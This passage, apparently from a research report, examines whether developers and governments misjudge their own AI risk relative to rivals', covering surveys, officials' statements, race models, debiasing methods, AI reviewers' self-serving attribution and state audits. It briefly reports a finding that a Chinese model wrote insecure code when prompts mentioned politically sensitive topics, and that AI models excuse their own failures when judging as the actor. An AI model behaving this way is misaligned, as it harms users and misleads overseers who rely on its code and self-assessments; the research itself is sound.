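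Cheng's third study is the best designed of the three for finding a double standard. It held an AI model's performance constant and attributed the model to the domestic nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. The open-source label, like the unnamed owner in the test of incident reports, can help separate leniency toward the domestic nation from harshness toward the rival. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. However, the published abstract omits the sample sizes, effect sizes and results for the open-source version, so it isn't yet clear whether leniency or harshness contributes more to the gap.

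Even a large effect in such an experiment would not prove bias, because a buyer who learns from the label that a model is Chinese also learns which government can put pressure on its maker. In a column in the Taipei Times, Catherine Thorbecke describes evidence that origin has sometimes mattered in practice. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. Cognition, an American company that built a coding model on a Chinese one, later looked for the same behaviour in newer models and in its own tool and found no statistically meaningful difference.

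Thorbecke concludes that national origin is a poor proxy for reliability. That seems right for buyers who can test the model, though those who can't may reasonably give origin some weight. An experiment on control would therefore need to tell participants more than the country. It could describe the same safeguards, test results and past failures under each country label, then ask participants to estimate the chance that the developer loses control of the system. If their estimates still differed by country, the difference would be much harder to justify.

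### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On a five-point scale, respondents rated DeepSeek's competence and reliability at 3.58 on average and ChatGPT's at 3.50, a very small difference. The gap was larger for emotional trust, such as being willing to tell the system about one's feelings, where DeepSeek averaged 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18.

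Both gaps depended on what people thought of their own government's handling of AI. The researchers compared people one standard deviation below the average in this respect with people one standard deviation above it:

| Kind of trust in the AI | Trust in the government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | -0.02 |
| Competence | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
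| Emotional | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People with low trust in the government barely preferred DeepSeek. As with American Democrats and Republicans, people trusted their own side more when they trusted whoever was in charge of it, though the survey can't show that one caused the other. Its participants were also unusual, because China restricts ChatGPT and people often need special software to use it. Those who take the trouble probably think better of ChatGPT than most Chinese people do, so the preference for DeepSeek may be stronger in the general population.

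In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang report on interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools, and their reasons were rarely technical. A teacher spoke out of loyalty, saying that using a Chinese model felt like "supporting our own team". An office worker's reason was more practical. She could seek protection as a citizen if a Chinese company leaked her data, but if the data ended up in the United States, she "wouldn't even know which number to call". She does have more control over what happens after a leak by a Chinese company, so her preference need not involve an illusion.

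A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she suspected that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she preferred ChatGPT, so that the Chinese government wouldn't know what she had said. She seems to apply the same standard to both systems, keeping information away from anyone who could use it against her, although Qu and Wang call this an apparent double standard. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT for a different reason. When he asked about the Chinese government's shortcomings, it gave specific criticisms, whereas Chinese models gave stock answers.

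These people were judging who would see their data, who would answer honestly and whom they wanted to support, not whether DeepSeek or OpenAI could stop a system that had turned against its makers. A survey that combines such answers into one score for "trust in domestic AI" can make a sensible concern about privacy look like national bias.

### Support for military AI

Citizens have a stronger reason to care whose AI it is if a government uses it as a weapon. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, in January 2026. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

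The survey had no question comparing people's own military's AI with a rival's, but its data can test some explanations for why they might support military AI, including fear of a rival. If people supported it mainly because they feared China, those who trusted China least should have supported it most. The researchers found no clear link between distrust of China and support in any of the nine countries, even Taiwan, though a link would be hard to detect where nearly everybody distrusts China. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive.

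Confidence in one's own side is another explanation. Americans and British people who trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world were more supportive. The effect was small, since an American with the highest possible trust would be about 0.4 points more supportive than one with the lowest, other things being equal. Nationality also explained little, as only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries.

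Survey respondents who saw more risk in AI, including the risk that humans lose control, were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people may want their own military to have AI because they think it is dangerous and other countries will have it. That position is coherent and doesn't require believing that one's own side can control the technology. But the result could also come from some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. This tendency could also explain why respondents who saw more benefits in AI, and those who had more confidence in the international order, were more supportive too.

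People did care about control in one respect. They supported the fully autonomous weapon least in every country, so despite their fear of rivals, they did not consider all uses equally acceptable.

### What officials say

No survey has measured how American and Chinese officials rate the risk that their own country or the other will lose control of its AI. Researchers have to infer these beliefs from public statements, which officials also have reasons to use to reassure voters and put pressure on rivals.

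In September 2026, when people at the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Bessent was predicting China's conduct and judging how bad it would be to come second. He did not say that American companies had their systems under control or that Chinese companies didn't. An official could say the same thing whether he put the chance of losing control of American AI at 1%, or at 20% but thought a Chinese lead would be worse. Taken literally, "nothing else matters" would mean that even a runaway American system matters less than a Chinese lead. He probably didn't mean it literally, so it would be a mistake to infer his estimate of the risk from it.

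The statement could also be a bargaining position. A government that announces it would pause alone gives away a concession it could have traded for a Chinese pause. The two governments agreed that same month to talk about AI incidents, so Bessent had reason to sound unwilling whatever he believed.

Bessent said that the Americans "can't" pause but that the Chinese "won't". This wording suggests that he attributes American racing to circumstances and Chinese racing to choice, as the actor-observer asymmetry predicts for conduct that others might criticise. The employees who signed the petition for a slowdown were more even-handed, since they made the same excuse for every lab. One sentence is weak evidence, though, and Bessent might well accept that Beijing feels the same pressure. A Chinese official could quote him as proof that the Americans won't pause, and argue that China therefore can't.

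The fear of falling behind exists in China too. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* recounts that schoolchildren there learn a saying, inspired by Stalin, that "backwardness brings on beatings by others". The saying expresses a fear of defeat, not a judgment about who controls AI better. It is also weaker evidence than Bessent's statement, because a proverb taught in school is not government policy. Li Yang's column in China Daily did compare the two countries' control of AI, but Li was writing as a commentator.

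American leaders of both parties have talked more about rivalry than about control. Pew Research Center notes that Trump has said the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", while Biden wanted to keep AI from adversaries who might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes. A person can want the lead, or worry about what adversaries would deliberately do with AI, without believing that American AI is less likely to escape human control.

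Researchers could ask the American and Chinese governments what each would do if the other stopped and inspectors could confirm it. If American officials want to race only because China won't pause, a verified Chinese pause would remove their reason. If they still refused to pause, they might want the lead for its own sake, or they might not think their systems dangerous enough to justify stopping. The same reasoning applies to Chinese officials. Officials might not answer honestly in public, but Friedman's surveys of security officials show that researchers can collect thousands of probability estimates from people in government. A confidential survey could ask officials in each country how likely each country's developers are to lose control of an AI system.

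## Telling bias from good reasons, and what a mistake costs

Suppose a confidential survey found that American officials put the chance of losing control of a system at 3% for American developers and 10% for Chinese ones. Bias would be only one possible explanation. The officials might know more about American systems, American developers might really have more control, or the officials might have been thinking about whose success they would prefer. If they had spoken in public, they might also have been protecting an industry or trying to influence somebody. Researchers can test these explanations against one another because they lead to different predictions.

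### What the owner knows

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are unsafe, meaning that they will cause a serious accident. Before any tests, each system has a 10% chance of being one of the 100. Developers then run a test that gives a favourable result for 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a favourable result is four times likelier from a safe system. 720 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a system is unsafe if it passed is:

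20 / (720 + 20) = 2.7%

A developer whose system passed should therefore put its own risk at 2.7%. If it knows nothing about a rival's tests, it should leave the rival's risk at 10%. The two estimates then differ by 7.3 percentage points without any bias.

The gap should close when the rival publishes equally good results from an equally good test, because the rival's risk is then 2.7% too. A developer that still says 10% needs another reason, such as evidence that the rival cheated. People can disagree about which tests are equally good, so it helps to have a ranking made in advance. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, offers one in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous abilities ranks fairly high. Patching a dangerous behaviour without understanding it ranks lower, and safety arguments that no outsider has examined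 rank near the bottom. A developer that trusts its own unexamined argument but demands extensive testing from a rival is applying a double standard.

Better information should also make some developers rate their own system as more dangerous than a rival's. In the example, 260 systems fail the test and 80 of those are unsafe, so the developers of failing systems should put their own risk at 31% and an untested rival's at 10%. If developers test honestly, about a quarter should rate their own system as more dangerous. If nearly all rate their own as safer, better information probably doesn't fully explain their ratings.

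That prediction depends on how systems turn out compared with what people expected. Moore and Small (2007) attribute people's tendency to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones to their having more information about themselves than about others. Someone who finds a test easy learns that she did well, but has less reason to raise her estimate of everybody else's score. Similarly, if most AI systems proved safer than expected, most developers could reasonably rate their own as safer than the rest until they saw the others' results.

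A rival's silence is also evidence about whether its system is safe. If developers publish half of their favourable results and none of their bad ones, 630 of the 1,000 systems will have no published result, and 90 of those are unsafe. This raises the risk for a silent rival from 10% to 14%. But a developer may also keep quiet for competitive reasons. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability, which helps them defend themselves but also hints to a competitor that the laboratory is making progress. Advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up. A silent laboratory could therefore be well aware of the danger.

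### Control, interests and money

Real control justifies rating one's own system as safer than a rival's, but only by as much as that control reduces the risk. If safeguards leave one developer with a failure rate of 0.5% and its rival with 1%, the rival's system is twice as risky, and a judge who calls it ten times as risky needs some other justification. The ratings should also differ only for the failures that the safeguards prevent. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting files doesn't stop a thief from copying the model, so someone who is equally confident about both may be relying on a general faith in their own side.

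Interests affect how much people mind an outcome, but they shouldn't affect how likely people think it is. Researchers can separate the two by asking about the chance of an accident that would harm everyone equally, and then how bad it would be if the rival won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, so the two outcomes need separate questions. If an official's answer about accidents changes when only the rival's aims change, that looks more like bias than a good reason.

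Money can affect what people say, what they believe, or both. Yampolskiy (2021) argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* that developers whose careers and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compared them with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He listed optimism bias as a separate cause. Even a sincere low estimate of risk could come from financial interest, optimism or good evidence. To test whether money affects these estimates, researchers could compare employees who do the same work but own different amounts of stock.

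Commercial motives don't always favour reassurance. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 "fear-based marketing", since a warning about what a model can do also advertises it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics of a slowdown have similarly said government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. A commercial motive that can explain both reassurance and alarm doesn't explain either very well, so anyone who proposes one should say beforehand which statement would be profitable.

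People may also call a rival dangerous to win support for something they want to do anyway. To check for this, the post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests that laboratories name specific, verifiable observations that would make them consider stopping. A company that says it builds only because a careless rival is close behind could say how large a lead would be enough for it to stop, and outsiders could then see whether it does.

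Someone's willingness to pause is hard to test if it depends on a condition that is unlikely to be met. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". He may well have meant it, but his answer commits him to little because it is so unlikely that every competitor would pause.

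### Why the builders may be the optimists

Selection can make builders too optimistic even if nobody's judgement is biased. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider several agents who can each undertake a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the project's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one agent mistakenly thinks it is beneficial. With N agents who each have a probability p of making that mistake, the chance is:

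P = 1 - (1 - p)^N

If the project's true value is -1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p, the chance that any one agent goes ahead, is about 16%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits there but hadn't.

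Many groups may be in Austin's position with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of these programmes could probably not build a dangerous system, and groups that read the same research tend to make the same errors, so the curse is weaker than it would be with 72 independent agents.

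The curse explains why builders underestimate danger. Whether it also explains why they think their own system is safer than others depends on what they misjudge. Suppose every group's design has a true risk of 20%. Half the groups estimate their own design's risk at 10% and half at 30%, and all of them estimate other groups' designs correctly. If only the first half build, every builder will rate its own design 10 points safer than the others, even though the groups were right on average. But if the groups had misjudged a danger common to all designs, the builders would put every design at 10% and see no difference between their own and others'.

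Eric Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that a similar process can produce several apparent biases. People who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated. If they start from different beliefs, they also tend to expect to outperform others, credit their successes to their choice and blame failures on outside causes. This pattern of credit and blame looks like self-serving attribution, but it doesn't require a wish to look good.

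As with job candidates choosing a lab, researchers can separate selection from wishful thinking by asking groups to estimate the risk before they decide whether to build, and by including the groups that then decide against it. If selection is the only cause, the groups that declined will have been too pessimistic, and the average estimate across all groups will be about right. If that average is too low, the groups share a bias. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, apparently because they did not allow for selection. People can make this mistake without having a flattering view of themselves.

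A careful agent can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the project's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational agents would make such an adjustment, but could still do far better by voting.

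A harder objection is that historical examples seem to support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that Galileo might have given up his astronomy if he had followed their advice to defer to the group, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record also can't include a disaster that left nobody to record it, so it is weak evidence about the most dangerous projects.

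### What a mistaken gap costs

This example shows how a mistaken gap between the risks assigned to one's own system and a rival's can change a decision. A government and its rival can each build a powerful AI system, and the true risk of disaster is 20% whoever builds it. If the government holds back, there is a 90% chance that the rival will build. If the government builds, it displaces the rival, so only one system is ever built.

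Risk if the government holds back: 0.9 × 20% = 18%

Risk if it builds: 20%

Holding back is slightly safer. Suppose the government puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%. It will calculate a risk of 27% if it holds back and 10% if it builds. It therefore builds, believing this cuts the risk by 17 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 2. It would also build if it made a much smaller error, underestimating its own risk by 1.1 points and overestimating its rival's by the same amount.

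The mistake costs only 2 points here because the rival would probably have built its system anyway. It can cost far more if the rival is less determined:

| Chance the rival builds if the government holds back | True risk of holding back | Risk of holding back as the government sees it | Decision | Risk added by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 27% | Builds | 2 points |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | Builds | 10 points |
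| 40% | 8% | 12% | Builds | 12 points |
| 30% | 6% | 9% | Holds back | None |

The government also has to judge how likely the rival is to build the technology, and can get this wrong too. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to develop one. Saunders warns laboratories not to "race your own shadow" by assuming, without checking, that a race is close.

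Dismissing a real gap can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the government's system has a 10% risk and its rival's has a 30% risk. If the rival has a 90% chance of building, holding back raises the risk from 10% to 27%. Ignoring a real gap therefore adds 17 points of risk, while trusting a false one adds 2. To minimise the risk of disaster, the government should then build if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the gap is real. If the rival's chance of building is 50%, ignoring a real gap adds 5 points and trusting a false one adds 10, so the government should be at least two thirds sure that the gap is real before it builds.

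These results assume that only disasters count, not who gains power, that there is no risk if neither side builds, that the rival's chance of building doesn't depend on how the government behaves, and that hurrying doesn't make a system more dangerous. The last assumption is doubtful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If hurrying raised the true risk of the government's system from 20% to 25%, building would add 7 percentage points to the risk of disaster instead of 2.

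Displacement matters even more. Suppose the rival has the same 90% chance of building whatever the government does, and that accidents with the two systems are independent. The biased government would then see a 27% risk of at least one disaster if it held back, and this risk if it built:

1 - (0.9 × 0.73) = 34%

If a rival will never pause, a second system won't replace the first. A government that cares only about avoiding a disaster should then hold back, even if it greatly overrates its own safety. An official who says that the rival will never pause therefore weakens the safety argument for building, but may still have a good argument about power.

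### A race in which nobody is mistaken

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled an AI race in which teams take dangerous risks without misjudging them. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 - e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

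Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team wins one time in n anyway, and its AI would then be more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

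s = μ / (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, all the teams choose complete safety.) With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The formulas in the paper give these risks for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
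| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. So does a higher μ, because skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage. Extra teams usually raise the risk, although they can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skip precautions.

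That result concerns information about capability, so it is an argument against publishing safety tests only if the tests also reveal how capable a system is. It also depends on the best-placed team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They found that a race is safer when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each side knows only its own, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

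Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity between teams, uncertainty about how safe a system is, and gradual back and forth between the teams. Their teams also can't decline to race. The most important omission for judging bias is error. Each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the model can't represent a team that misjudges its own risk relative to others'. Even so, the risk is at least 80% with five hostile teams, so racing is poor evidence that a developer has an illusion of control.

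An experiment with people also suggests this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' position in the race and earlier events in the game helped to explain their unsafe choices. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict those choices after the researchers accounted for position and history. These analyses were exploratory, so they need repeating.

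Newer models differ on whether misjudging the danger would change behaviour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains so much that players ignore a catastrophe they would all share, however large. If that is right, correcting an estimate of the shared danger would not slow anybody down. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, a high enough danger rules out permanent racing. Firms that underestimated the danger might race when firms that judged it accurately would have slowed down.

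Misjudging the rival could be worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but are unsure whether the other is the kind of firm that never stops. If they trust each other too little, both keep going until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.

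## Ways to correct the judgement and how well they work

Individuals can try to correct their own judgement, organisations can arrange decisions so that their members' biases matter less, and rivals can agree to check each other. Psychologists have mostly tested the remedies for individuals, with mixed results. Remedies that need rivals to cooperate are largely untested.

### Warning people about bias

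Telling people about a bias is easy, but they tend to think it affects somebody else. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, including self-serving attribution. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might be less biased than most people, so the next survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less biased, giving themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, which cannot be right for the class as a whole.

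The students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking. People easily notice these traits in themselves, but bias is harder to notice. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2006) argues that people look inside themselves for a biased motive, find none and conclude that they are being objective. Teaching people how little introspection reveals removed this blind spot, but Pronin left open whether they would then correct their judgements.

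A warning about bias could make a rivalry worse. Engineers who learn about the illusion of control may use it to explain a rival company's confidence. Pronin describes experiments in which researchers led some people to see terrorists as biased and others to see them as objective. Those who saw them as biased favoured bombs and ground strikes, while the others favoured negotiation.

In *Willing to War*, a 2007 Harvard Magazine article, Jonathan Renshon, who wrote *Hawkish Biases* with Kahneman, described two results. In a simulated negotiation at Harvard Business School, people who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than people who hadn't. But when researchers made people more aware of the fundamental attribution error, the error became more pronounced. Perhaps a warning about overconfidence is easier to act on because people can lower their estimates.

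Giving people information about a risk does not reliably correct their judgement of it. Weinstein and Klein (2002), in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions*, tried several ways of presenting risk factors for health problems, and none consistently reduced people's optimism about their own risk. Versions designed to increase that optimism often did.

Reviewing one's own conduct can backfire too. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a study in which some women in the US Marines listed their past sexual encounters and the contraception they had used, then estimated their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Their estimates were lower than those of Marines who had not made the list, and lower than the pregnancy rate among similar Marines. They had apparently thought mostly about the times they took precautions. A developer that lists its safeguards before estimating the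 chance of an accident could make the same mistake.

People may be less optimistic if they expect to find out soon whether they were right. In another experiment that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe, students thought they were less likely than the average student to test positive for a serious medical condition. When they learned that their results would arrive in moments instead of weeks, they rated their risk as average. Anxiety explained the change, so the result doesn't show that they were reasoning better.

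### Considering the opposite and the outside view

Specific instructions seem to work better than general warnings. In 1984, Charles Lord and two colleagues gave people with strong opinions about the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. As Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) recounts, they told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible". They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The first instruction had little effect, but the second largely removed the bias. An engineer who dismisses a worrying test because it covered only 50 tasks could ask whether she would have dismissed a reassuring test of the same size.

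In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people choose between two answers to a question and state how likely their choice was to be right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when they first listed reasons for and against each answer. In a further experiment, giving a reason against the chosen answer helped, but giving a reason for it did not, perhaps because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested number influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it. Listing arguments against a developer's own estimate might therefore help a reviewer who has already seen it.

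Considering the weaknesses of one's own position can also help opponents agree. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs played the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to settle it. Reading about self-serving bias did not make them more likely to settle. But when they also had to list the weaknesses in their own case, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs without these instructions.

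The outside view means estimating a risk from the record of similar cases instead of the details of one's own. Pronin notes that people use such records more when judging others than when judging themselves. Recalling the record may not be enough. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Recalling how long earlier assignments had taken did little to make the predictions more realistic, unless the students also had to describe how the new one could go the same way.

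Those students were predicting deadlines, so it is unclear whether the outside view would improve estimates of AI accidents. Developers would also have to agree on which cases are similar. An agent that handles customer records could be compared with earlier agents, new software in general or human clerks, and each comparison might give a very different estimate of the risk.

### What an organisation can do

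An organisation can run a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Collins's *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons.

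Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not show that they were. The students who imagined failure also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. A team could therefore finish a premortem feeling reassured by solutions it has not yet carried out.

Swapping names could expose a double standard in how a company judges safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company could also remove the names from its own safety case and a rival's, as in the blind coding of accident reports, and have the same reviewers judge both. Both ideas are only proposals so far. Researchers have changed the names on peace plans and AI models to measure bias, but those studies don't show that hiding names improves safety decisions.

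Rivals may refuse to share their safety cases, and engineers would probably recognise their own system. A company could instead ask its reviewers to list the evidence they would demand from a rival, then apply those demands to its own system.

Giving the decision to people who did not build the system has some experimental support, although not from AI. In one version of the lawsuit experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side had apparently affected how they read the evidence. Moving an engineer to a review team after she has spent a year on the project may therefore come too late to make her impartial.

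Reviewers who did not build the system know less about it, so they need the builders to supply evidence and answer questions. Reviewers who work for the same company as the builders may also share its interest in releasing the product.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models used as reviewers may also judge a failure differently depending on whose it is. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 invented failures. In half, an AI agent had failed to do what a person wanted, and either the agent or the person's instructions could be to blame. In the other half, one AI agent planned a task and another carried it out. The researchers had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, write the cases so that no explanation was clearly right.

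Six models judged each case twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Each time, they had to choose between a fault in the agent and an external cause. The models showed the standard actor-observer asymmetry, blaming circumstances when judging as the failed agent and blaming the agent when judging as the auditor, in 5% to 29% of the human-agent cases, depending on the model, and in 23% to 31% of the agent-agent cases.

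Some of these changes could be random, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. The reverse asymmetry appeared in only 1% to 4% of human-agent cases and 3% to 10% of agent-agent cases, so the assigned role clearly mattered. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.1 in the human-agent cases, where it showed the standard asymmetry five times and the reverse once. If both directions were equally likely, at least five of six cases would show the standard asymmetry about 11% of the time.

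GPT-5.1 was consistent in those cases mainly because it blamed the agent in both roles 94 times out of 100. A reviewer that always blames the agent would show no asymmetry, but that is not necessarily fair, since the cases were meant to be ambiguous.

Li and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to correct the asymmetry. They used tasks with a known cause of failure, in which the model had to answer a question from documents that another component had retrieved. The cause was external if the documents lacked the necessary information, and internal if they were sufficient but the answer was wrong. The model learned to give the explanation its role suggested, challenge it from the opposing point of view and then settle on one that fitted the evidence. Further training rewarded it for following this format, identifying the right cause and answering the question correctly.

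The researchers tested the model on questions about finance and databases. In this table, the finance result comes first in each pair:

| Version of the model | Identified the cause correctly | Showed the standard asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in both roles, with no remedy | 50.0%, 35.4% | 22.7%, 22.2% |
| Told to consider both sides and reconcile them | 57.6%, 45.8% | 14.1%, 15.6% |
| Trained to do so | 71.2%, 61.4% | 5.4%, 10.2% |

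The training helped a good deal, but the model still misidentified the cause in 29% of the finance cases and 39% of the database cases. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because in these tests the version with no remedy was instructed to be defensive as the actor and critical as the observer. Some of its asymmetry therefore came from following those instructions. The invented failures and two kinds of task may also be poor guides to real accidents, and stronger models have appeared since.

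The study swapped roles, not the names of companies, so it doesn't show whether a model is lenient towards its own developer's systems. An organisation could still use the method by having an AI reviewer judge each accident in both roles and sending the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This check would miss errors that the reviewer makes in both roles.

Simply adding a critic may not help. In a simulated sales negotiation, a critical reviewer reduced an AI seller's total profit from $157 to $135. When the seller had to reconcile the two points of view, its profit was $168.

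### What rivals can do together

Rival developers or governments could agree on common tests, share incident reports and admit outside assessors whom both trust. These are mostly proposals, and there is no good evidence yet that they make AI rivals judge each other more accurately. Researchers could test this using the channel for AI incidents that the White House announced in September 2026. They could ask officials in both countries for confidential risk estimates before and after the governments exchange reports.

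Knowing more about a rival may correct people's judgement of the rival's risk but not of their own. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found that when people compare themselves with a friend instead of the average person, they see less risk for the other person but no more for themselves. Sharing test results could therefore leave each side complacent about its own system, as in the example of the five developers.

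Outside audits could address that complacency. Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must then have an annual audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require independent audits.

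According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audits are meant to show whether a company's safety processes work as intended, without relying on the company's own reports. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check each company against its own standards. A developer that underestimates a danger may set itself a weak standard and pass. Two rivals could also pass audits against different standards, so the results would not show whose system is safer.

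Developers will hire their own auditors, which can be a problem even if the auditors are formally independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. The researchers also assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. Rival AI developers could pay into a similar fund.

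Rivals may still learn little about each other from audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the Illinois bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. An assessor whom both sides trust could examine the confidential evidence and publish only the conclusions, but each side would have to accept conclusions that favoured the other.

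### A checklist for one safety claim

Suppose a company, Cedar, says its AI agent is safe enough to handle hospital records but its rival Dogwood's is not. The figures below are invented.

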